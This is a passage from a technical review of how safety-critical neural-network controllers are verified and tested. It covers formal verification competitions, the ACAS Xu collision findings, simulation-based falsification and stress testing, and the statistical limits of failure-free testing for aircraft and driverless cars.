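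These figures probably understate false proofs, because the competition exposes one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the transformer checks, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases and received credit for every one, while the winner proved 123. The designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would have been hard to expose. ACT had also given ten wrong answers elsewhere. Its 200 proofs may all be correct, but the score is weak evidence for that.

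Some tools also report a property as proved without a sound proof. SobolBox searches for extreme outputs by sampling and reports that a property holds if the extremes it has found do not violate it. Its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound, yet the competition counted 204 of them as solved. Before accepting a proof, a reviewer should ask what the tool's positive answer means and whether a second tool gives the same answer. Ideally, the tool would also output a proof that a small, separate program could check, which the organisers hope to require eventually.

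Many proofs assume the network computes in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. The order of additions can therefore change the result, and two computers may add in different orders. A property proved for exact arithmetic may then fail by a tiny amount on the aircraft's own processor.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating the property, so the rules could treat one tool's proof and another tool's refutation of the same property as both correct. The 2026 rules no longer allow tolerance on the inputs. If a counterexample misses the required output by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it gets full points, but it does not count against a tool that proved the property.

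The results appear to contain such a conflict. In 50 checks of adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN produced 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and another tool, PyRAT, each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one check must have received both a proof and a counterexample. No tool lost points. The tolerance rule probably explains this. A safety review can address the problem by proving the property with a margin larger than any rounding error and analysing the version of the network that will run on the machine.

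### Reachable sets

All these checks concern the open loop, in which the network receives an input and produces one output. To rule out a hazard, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which each output affects the next input.

One approach is to calculate reachable sets. Analysts start with all the states the machine could be in, work out every command the network might give, apply the laws of motion, and obtain the set of possible states one step later. They repeat this for as many steps as they need. If no set contains a dangerous state, the machine is safe for that period.

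Losing the connections between values, which made the interval result too wide, causes a bigger problem here because the error grows with each step. Suppose a lane-keeping function steers a car back by half its distance from the centre of the lane at each step. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre, so the correction is at most 0.5 metres either way. If the analysis adds these two ranges and ignores the fact that the correction always opposes the offset, it concludes that the car could be 1.5 metres off after one step and 2.25 metres off after two. The car is actually at most 0.5 metres off after one step and 0.25 metres off after two.

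Tools avoid much of this growth by replacing simple boxes with shapes that record how quantities depend on each other. These shapes take more computation, and they still grow when the network or the motion is strongly nonlinear. The result also covers only a fixed number of steps, which is enough for an aircraft encounter but not for a car that drives for hours.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

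A barrier function can cover unlimited time. It assigns a number B to every state of the machine, and the proof has three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every possible starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- If B is zero or negative now, it is still zero or negative after the next step.

Together they mean that the machine can never reach an unsafe state, because it would have to cross zero to get there.

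For the lane-keeping car, let x be the offset from the lane centre in metres, and suppose a gust can push the car up to 0.4 metres per step. The next offset is 0.5x plus the gust. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre and leaves its lane at 1.5 metres. The function B = |x| − 1 satisfies all three conditions, since a car 1 metre off can be at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 metres off after the next step.

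If gusts can reach 0.6 metres, a car 1 metre off may end up 1.1 metres off, and the third condition fails. But the car is still safe, because B = |x| − 1.2 works for these stronger gusts. So a failed certificate may only mean that the engineers need a better function.

Engineers can use a Lyapunov function, V, to prove that the machine settles at its target state. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step until the machine reaches the target. Without gusts, V = x² works for the car because each step reduces V to a quarter of its value. Engineers can also use V to bound the machine's state, because if V always falls, a machine that starts with V below some limit stays below it.

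Both methods reduce a question about an endless run to a question about one step. Engineers can join the control network, the equations of motion and the certificate into one larger network, and give that to an ordinary verifier. Two sets of checks in the 2026 competition used this approach. The first covered control tasks with two to six state variables. The best tools settled all 12 checks and found counterexamples to half. The second covered the stability of a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane. Two tools settled all 80 checks, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, and no other tool settled more than nine.

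These results are encouraging for small controllers, but the joined network for the drone has only 275 parameters. It also includes a second small network, which the designers trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion so that verifiers would have only rectified linear units to handle. The 68 proofs therefore apply to the imitation. To extend them to the drone, somebody would have to bound the difference between the two and include it in the proof, as the car example does with gusts.

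### Why ACAS Xu was unsafe in closed loop

Every second, the ACAS Xu prototype chooses one of its 45 networks based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. It then gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that this loop prevents near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft at the same height come within 500 feet of each other.

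Their assumptions favoured the system. Sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every instruction exactly and at once, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew straight. The method worked backwards from the collision:

1. They changed the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before it runs a network. All states in one grid cell then receive the same advice.
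2. They divided the collision states into 1,267,200 groups by position, speeds, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft were closing vertically.
3. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks and kept only the states in which the advice would have led to the collision.
4. They repeated this second by second. If no states remained, that collision was impossible. If the trail led back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where encounters begin, they had found a collision course.

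The search usually found a collision course within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting positions with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. They describe four such encounters:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, and the aircraft still come within 309 feet |
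| 114 | 1,100 | The intruder approaches from behind, and the system turns the aircraft back into its path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft start at different heights and are 498.5 feet apart when they reach the same one |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switches from a gentle left turn to a hard right turn late in a 159-second encounter |

The encounter from behind is the most worrying, because the aircraft had already left the intruder's path and would have been safe without the system. In the slow encounter of 159 seconds, the advice switched just as the angle to the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft. At that point, the network's input for the angle jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, although the direction barely changes. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

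For the first encounter, they suggest a longer range or new advice, "do not turn". Range was probably not the only problem. The recorded positions show that the aircraft was still about 6,000 feet from the intruder's line of flight when the intruder came into range, so it had room to turn away before reaching that line.

All of this is consistent with the earlier proofs. One property that Katz and colleagues studied requires a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It covers a single output from one network and doesn't specify which way to turn, what advice should follow a second later, or where the aircraft will be after a minute. In the first encounter, the system advised right turns for almost a minute. Each was acceptable advice for an intruder in range, but together they led to a near collision. The proofs limited the outputs but didn't establish whether the aircraft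 could reach a hazardous state.

Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system avoids every collision their model covers if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The result does not hold between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, as the third encounter shows. An operator could rely on the proof only if the aircraft's software rounded its inputs in the same way. That requirement may be acceptable, because the method only has to run the network, whatever its size or design, and so avoids the mismatch between exact and computer arithmetic. Rounding usually makes the controller perform slightly worse.

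Random simulation found some of the collisions but missed the extreme ones. With both aircraft at the same height, an average batch of 1.5 million encounters contained 17 collisions. In 150 million encounters, no collision occurred with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882. Bak and Tran also criticise the usual measure for such systems, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can score well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

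### What the assumptions do to each kind of result

Favourable assumptions make a counterexample stronger but a proof weaker. If the aircraft collide even with perfect sensors and instant turns, noise or a slow pilot cannot be the cause. A proof that relies on the same assumptions applies only where they hold. Bak and Tran's collisions are therefore firmer evidence about the prototype than their proof for fast aircraft is about a real flight, where an intruder may turn.

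Their proof also checks separation only once a second. Two fast aircraft flying towards each other can close at over 2,000 feet per second, fast enough to cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

Analysts can include imperfect sensors and pilots in a proof, but this takes more computation. Bak and Tran describe an earlier proof for Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, using a method that can allow for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay. That proof took 227 hours of processor time, even though it used smaller networks and fixed each aircraft's speed. Bak and Tran's own method, which makes ideal assumptions, took about a minute for the larger networks at the same two speeds. The two times are not directly comparable because the methods and computers differed.

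A reviewer can treat each assumption as part of a contract. For a closed-loop proof, the assumptions should include the largest sensor error, the longest delay, the range of speeds, how the other party may move, and how far the model of motion may differ from the real machine. Measurements must then support each assumption, and a run-time monitor can check some of them while the system is in use.

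### Certified systems

There appears to be no published case of a regulator certifying a product based on such a proof about a neural network. The fuel gauge is an early candidate, but Wilkinson and colleagues describe it as research in their 2016 report. They also state there that civil aviation had not used adaptive systems, and they count networks trained only during development as adaptive. The ACAS Xu networks that researchers analysed were early prototypes.

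Industry has continued to work on such proofs. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition's networks for estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts, and presents these networks as a realistic example for future avionics. The properties checked include whether the estimate stays stable when some sensor readings change by 5% to 40%, and whether it moves in the right direction as the readings shift. Seven tools settled all 62 checks, and 17 of the properties were false. The company's cruising-altitude network has come closer to approval, but the evidence for it comes from data and tests.

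## Searching for hazardous behaviour in simulation

Proofs about a whole control loop have so far been limited to small networks and simple equations of motion. For larger networks or more complicated surroundings, engineers treat the system as a black box. They connect it to a simulator, feed it inputs and check whether the simulated machine reaches a hazardous state.

In a random test, the simulator draws disturbances such as gusts, sensor noise and other drivers' manoeuvres about as often as they occur in reality. If one encounter in a million leads to a failure, testers need about a million runs to see one, and the uneventful runs don't help them find it. In a search, an algorithm chooses the disturbances and uses the result of each run to make the next one more dangerous.

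*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes three tasks for these algorithms, each needing more information than the one before: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

### Falsification and the distance to a hazard

Falsification means looking for a counterexample, which in a closed loop is a whole course of events. The algorithm needs to know whether it is getting closer, so engineers turn the safety property into a number. Suppose two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. If the two separations at time *t* are *h* and *v*, the distance to the hazard is

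$$\rho = \min_t\; \max\big(h(t)-500,\; v(t)-100\big)$$

The formula takes the larger margin because either separation is enough to keep the aircraft safe. It then takes the lowest value over time because one unsafe moment makes the whole encounter unsafe. If the aircraft are 700 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet vertically at the least safe moment, ρ is 200. If an earlier turn by the intruder cuts the horizontal gap to 560 feet, ρ falls to 60, so the algorithm keeps that turn and varies it further. A negative ρ means the algorithm has found a counterexample.

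This number, usually called robustness, can mislead the search. When the aircraft are 5,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, ρ is 4,500. Closing the vertical gap does not change ρ, even though a collision requires closing both gaps. Corso and colleagues list this as a known difficulty, since quantities with large values can dominate the others. Engineers can rescale the quantities, but only if they know the range of each.

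### Adaptive stress testing

A search that minimises only the distance often ends in an accident that nobody could prevent, such as an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore looked for the most likely path to a failure. They trained an adversary by reinforcement learning to choose the disturbance *x* in each state *s* of the simulation, with the reward

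$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every step before the end}\end{cases}$$

*R_E* is a fixed bonus, *d* is the distance by which the run missed a failure, and *p* is the probability of the disturbance in real operation. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the adversary gets the highest reward for the most probable sequence that still ends in failure. If two pairs of disturbances both lead to failure, a pair with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 (0.02 together) gets a higher reward than a pair with 0.5 and 0.01 (0.005 together).

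The team tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, a relative of ACAS Xu that was meant to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large aircraft carried at the time. The FAA supplied the software in compiled form, so the team could not read its internal state or restart it halfway through an encounter. The adversary instead chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the algorithm could replay a promising sequence from the start and change its ending. Because the method needs no access to the system's internals, it would work the same way on a neural network.

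| What the search looked for | Starting positions searched | Starting positions that led to a near collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, both with ACAS Xa | 100 | 18 |
| Three aircraft, all with ACAS Xa | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS Xa fails where TCAS succeeds | 2,700 | 10 |
| TCAS fails where ACAS Xa succeeds | 2,700 | 22 |

Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found no near collisions in the same computing time. The 18 in 100 came from encounters that started in dangerous positions and that the adversary then made worse, so it is not a collision rate. In about six million random encounters, a later prototype had near collisions in roughly 2 out of 10,000.

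The search with three aircraft produced the most useful finding. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and then instructions to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Many of the other failures required a pilot to fly against the advice for several seconds or to dive suddenly at another aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged that some of these would be even rarer in reality than in the simulation, because it left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive. The "most likely" failure is therefore the most likely only under the probabilities assumed in the simulator.

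### Importance sampling: turning a search into a failure rate

A search makes failures common on purpose, so counting them gives a wildly inflated failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, set out the estimate for *n* runs:

$$\hat{P}(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The term *f* is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 otherwise, *p* is the real probability of that run's disturbances, and *q* is the probability that the search would choose them. A failure that the search made 1,000 times more likely than in reality counts as a thousandth of a failure.

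Suppose another car cuts in sharply on 1 trip in 10,000, and the car under test then crashes 1 time in 10. Its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000. If the simulator produces the cut-in on half of all runs, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 runs there will be about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true rate. A random test of 1,000 trips would probably contain no crashes.

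The method goes wrong when the search neglects a kind of failure. Suppose the car also crashes whenever a lorry sheds its load, which happens on 1 trip in 50,000 and makes the true crash rate three times as high. If the search never simulates a shed load, the estimate stays at 1 in 100,000, and nothing in the results reveals the error. If it simulates one in every million runs, the estimate is correct on average over many batches, but a batch of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss the event. In the rare batch that includes it, a single crash with a weight of 20 raises the estimate to about 2%.

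Searches for failures tend to find the same ones repeatedly. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, say that searches based on reinforcement learning exploit known failures too much and cover the rest poorly. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports the same problem in falsification generally, including adaptive stress testing. An adversary that has found one good way to cause a crash gains little by looking for another, but an estimate of the failure rate has to account for all of them.

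### Dense reinforcement learning for automated driving

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) is the best-known attempt to get an unbiased rate from a learned adversary. The researchers took the probability of each manoeuvre by the surrounding cars from recorded traffic. In their simulator, those cars drive naturally almost all the time, but at critical moments a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

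Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, which was to cause as many crashes as possible. Nearly all the training data came from moments when no crash was possible, and the little useful information got lost in it. The team therefore trained only on the critical moments, which meant skipping 99.8% of time steps in the main experiment. The reward penalised crashes with large weights because a few such crashes make the estimate unstable.

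On a simulated two-lane highway, with runs of 400 metres, the results were:

| | Natural traffic | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per run, unweighted | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Runs needed for an estimate within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

The first row shows that the adversary made crashes about 20,000 times more common, so the average crash had a weight of about 1/20,000. The figure of 190 million runs is as expected, because an estimate within 30% at 90% confidence takes about (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes, and 30 divided by the natural crash rate is 190 million. The adversary reduced the number of runs by a factor of about 2,100.

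The team also drove a real car, with an open-source automated driving system, on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. The team calculated that this would have taken 25 million and 21 million runs in natural traffic.

In Feng and colleagues' study, the finished adversary underestimated the crash rate when the network in training also chose its own training scenarios. They detected the error using a benchmark of about 234 million runs in natural traffic, and fixed it by choosing the training scenarios another way. A developer who uses such a method to avoid those runs has no benchmark, and could unknowingly report a rate that is too low. The probabilities also cover only moving vehicles and road layout, so the rate leaves out crashes due to weather.

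### Recent searches against learned policies

Work in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on making searches faster and less repetitive. *DreamTest* (2026) searches for starting conditions in which a trained reinforcement learning agent still fails. Simulating every candidate takes too long, so it uses a second learned model, which predicts how the surroundings develop, to select the conditions most likely to cause a failure.

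The paper also identifies two ways earlier evaluations exaggerated their success. Some relied on failures recorded during training, which the finished agent may no longer repeat. Others started the search from recorded failures and counted them again when the search returned to them. *DreamTest* reran every case with the finished agent and counted only new failures. By this measure, its best versions still found more failures on average than the alternatives across three benchmarks. A developer's report of "500 failures found" needs the same checks before a reviewer can compare it with other results.

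*ROBOGATE* (2026) maps the boundary between success and failure for robot policies, over quantities such as friction and object mass, instead of searching for the worst case. It samples in two stages and concentrates on the conditions where success turns into failure. This boundary is more useful for setting an operating domain because it provides limits that a single worst case would not. For example, an operator who knows that a gripper starts dropping objects above two kilograms can forbid heavier ones. Adaptive stress testing remains in use, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships.

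### What a counterexample or an empty search establishes

A counterexample proves that the system, as simulated, can reach the hazard, and a reviewer can confirm it by replaying one run. It doesn't show how often the failure would happen or whether a better system could have avoided it. In one crash produced by Feng and colleagues' adversary, three cars surrounded the car under test. A team has to decide whether such a crash shows a fault in the car or only an attack on it.

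A search that finds no failures establishes much less than one that finds some. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft cases, Lee and colleagues' search found no near collision from the starting position, and they could not tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed one. Random tests without failures support an upper limit on the failure rate because they sample real conditions, but a directed search does not, because its algorithm selects which conditions to test. Engineers can get some idea of how well a search detects failures by planting a known fault in the system and checking whether the search finds it.

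A search also cannot find failures that occur only under disturbances people did not include in it, such as fog in the case of the delivery drone. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that the results of particular tests are hard to generalise, and recommends formal methods to complement physical tests.

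### Do simulated failures happen on real hardware?

Few studies have replayed simulated failures with a real vehicle. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detailed copy of a Californian test track and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed and hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The tool varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked and how long they paused. It drew these values at random, so this was not a directed search, but the comparison with the track is just as informative. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. The team then ran seven cases with a real car and a pedestrian dummy:

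| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1.9–2.2 m | 1.6–6.2 m |
| Safe, with timings close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 | 4.1–5.9 m | 1.9–14.4 m |
| Safe, with timings far from unsafe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5.5–6.0 m | 2.8–9.0 m |

Scenarios that failed in simulation were also more often unsafe in physical tests, with 5 of 8 runs unsafe compared with 1 of 15 for scenarios that were safe in simulation. In one of the five unsafe runs, the car hit the pedestrian dummy after its perception software lost track of it for at least a second. But with only eight runs, the true share of simulated failures that recur in physical tests could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

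The distances in simulation and on the track agree poorly. The same case gave very different results from one track run to the next, partly because someone had to trigger the dummy by hand. When the team re-simulated four track runs using the timings measured on the track, the paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator is good enough for choosing track tests but not for deriving guarantees about the real car.

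*SO-101 Bench* (2026) paired simulated robot-arm episodes with real ones. The outcomes matched in 56% to 91% of pairs, depending on the policy. In 57 pairs the policy succeeded in simulation and failed in reality, while only 10 showed the reverse. One cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot pushed it away. The paper suggests treating simulated success rates as upper bounds, which is sensible for these tasks, but with a heavier real bin the simulated rates might have been too low.

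A simulator can also produce failures that the policy did not cause. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a learned policy correctly placed a can in a basket, but the physics engine wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall and threw it out at 22 metres per second. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of the policy's 44 failures contained such an event. When the team replayed the same actions but limited the speed at which the engine pushed objects apart, 21 of the 40 became successes. In new trials with the engine's fault repaired, the policy succeeded 98 times out of 100, up from 89. These failures occurred in an ordinary benchmark, without an adversary. An algorithm rewarded for finding failures could easily learn to trigger the engine's fault, and developers would then work on correcting a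 policy that was not at fault.

Testers can filter out some of these false failures with a second simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) took 236 scenarios in which a pedestrian-detection system was unsafe in one commercial simulator and reran them in another, where 212 (90%) were also unsafe. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it recurs in three simulators. This saves expensive track time, but three simulators can share an error, and a failure that appears only in the most realistic one may be genuine. A safety review should treat such a failure as unresolved until someone has explained it.

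Using more simulators does not help find failures that simulation misses altogether, which were the more common kind for the robot arms. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) studies one way to look for them, which is to rerun in the physical world the simulated successes in which the driving system steered unusually hard, strayed far from its line or was unusually uncertain. Simulated distance from the pedestrian would have been a poor guide on its own in Fremont and colleagues' tests. In their one unsafe physical run of a case that had been safe in simulation, the car came within 1.9 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.9 metres in the simulated run. The team had chosen that case because small changes in timing led to simulated failures.

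## Statistical testing: how much failure-free evidence is enough

Unlike a directed search, random testing can put an upper limit on the failure rate if testers draw the trials from the conditions of real use. The calculated amount of testing is feasible for modest safety objectives like the sign detector's, but the strictest objectives in aviation would require hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

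### The failure-free formula

The delivery drone's 20 perfect runs ruled out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 14%. The same calculation in reverse gives the number of trials needed to support a chosen limit. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a confidence of *C*, a system this bad may have at most a 1 − *C* chance of passing:

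$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At 95% confidence and for small *p*, the number of failure-free trials needed is close to 3/*p*. The sign detector is allowed to miss 2 signs in 10,000, so testers need 14,978 complete approaches to signs without a miss. One miss during testing raises the total to about 23,700 approaches, and two raise it to about 31,500.

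The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate above 2 in 10,000 would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the detector meets its objective. The test also rejects many detectors that meet the objective. A detector that misses 1 sign in 10,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 15,000 approaches without a miss. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector needs a miss rate about 28 times lower than the permitted rate.

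### Why testing cannot show very low rates

For airliners, the usual objective for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours. The formula then requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, or 340 years for a thousand. The objective is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even if a system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure during a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

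In the same year, Butler and Finelli examined several possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one experimental program, the failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over six bug removals. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

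Running the tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. A flight controller processes ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip. Butler and Finelli calculated that the last bug would take 19 to 66 years to appear even in a system that receives one input a minute and that testers can run 1,000 times faster.

Engineers could also combine two channels. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini explain that independence is unlikely because some inputs are harder than others, so a failure in one channel suggests that the other is receiving a hard input too. An example is two networks processing images taken facing the same low sun.

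Littlewood and Strigini also approach the problem from the observer's side. Someone with no prior opinion of a system, who has seen it run for *t*₀ hours without failure, should expect it to survive another *t* hours with probability

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 without failure, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. Anyone who is confident of a million failure-free hours after such a test must already have been confident before it.

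In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers let testers simulate far more operation than before. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks each output right or wrong can be trusted. Simulated and real paths differed by metres in Fremont and colleagues' track tests, so a billion simulated hours of driving would not support a claim of one failure in a billion real hours. Littlewood and Strigini also say that any numerical limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect about it, and they reject the common reading that they had set a fixed one, such as 1 in 10,000.

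Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, and others cite the 1993 argument to defend standards that check only the development process. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a calculation is useful when it reveals weak grounds for confidence. This is persuasive, because leaving out the number does not make the system safer. Standards have not resolved the disagreement either. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, while another part acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

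Designers can avoid the problem by relying less on one piece of software. Under British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s, designers could not assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants needed separate safeguards for any further reduction in risk. Testers can check that rate with about 30,000 failure-free demands.

### How far a car must drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applies the formula to driverless cars. It uses the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark and assumes a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The injury row below applies the same formula to the paper's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

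| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time with 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate no worse than human drivers', with no injuries in the test | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Death rate no worse than human drivers', with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

The last row is so high because measuring a fatality rate requires observing deaths, not just their absence. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the fatality rate of human drivers.

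These distances are mainly a barrier before release. A fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but during that time the public would be sharing the road with a system whose death rate is unknown. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other methods as well, and that some uncertainty will remain.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to shorten field tests of driver assistance and automated driving under ISO 21448. It finds that all of them have substantial gaps and none can fully replace driving on real roads. It also quotes a draft standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that cars that drive themselves in limited conditions need about as much road testing as current driver assistance. A test distance derived from the risk would be much longer, and more than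 developers could drive, so the suggestion seems to be based more on cost than on a safety argument.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

If test results alone cannot support a claim, engineers can use Bayesian statistics to combine them with what they believed before the test. They express those beliefs as a prior, which assigns probabilities across all possible failure rates. Few engineers could justify a complete prior, and when the test produces no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the conclusion.

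Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require much less evidence in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Assessors state a goal *g* for the failure rate, such as a hundredth of the human rate, and a probability θ that the system already meets it. They also state the lowest physically credible failure rate, which is above zero because a tyre can burst however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least confidence that the failure rate is at most *p*.

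In a failure-free test, the worst case is easy to describe. All the favourable belief sits exactly at *g*, the highest rate it allows. All the doubt sits just above *p*, where a bad system is hardest to expose. After *n* failure-free trials, the odds that the claim is true are

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\times\left(\frac{1-g}{1-p}\right)^n$$

With θ = 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double them. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a car would then have to drive 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance, to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. With θ = 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the car needs 476 million miles.

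The same calculation works for the sign detector. Suppose the goal is 2 misses in 100,000 approaches, ten times better than the objective:

| Belief before testing that the goal is met | Failure-free approaches for 95% confidence in the objective |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28,600 |
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 90% | 4,150 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% sure that the system meets the stricter goal needs no test. The reduction in testing comes from the prior belief, so a reviewer should examine that belief at least as closely as the test.

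A belief of 90% is hard to justify from experience alone. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development process has succeeded on all of *n* earlier products, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next one to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That probability reaches 90% after eight successes. Here, success means meeting the goal of 2 in 100,000, and showing that for each earlier detector would take about 150,000 failure-free approaches.

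Zhao and colleagues suggest a better source of confidence, a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without using machine learning. Engineers can verify the subsystem by conventional methods, and their confidence in it then supports confidence in the whole vehicle. This makes sense if the subsystem can recognise the danger without relying on the network.

The method also cannot support a failure rate below *g* after any amount of failure-free testing, because the assessor never stated any belief about lower rates. Once failures occur, the method no longer reduces the testing required. In an example with 43 deaths, conventional statistics requires about 5 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below the human one, and the conservative method requires 79 billion even with θ = 90%. Assessors also cannot reuse the worst-case prior for one question to answer another, because a prior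 that gives a cautious answer about whether the failure rate is below *p* can give too optimistic an estimate of the expected failure rate.

The level of detail in the records also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should intervene. A log may show that the monitor made four errors in 50,000 decisions, but not how many were false alarms and how many were missed dangers. They find that assessors who try to use such coarse records cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

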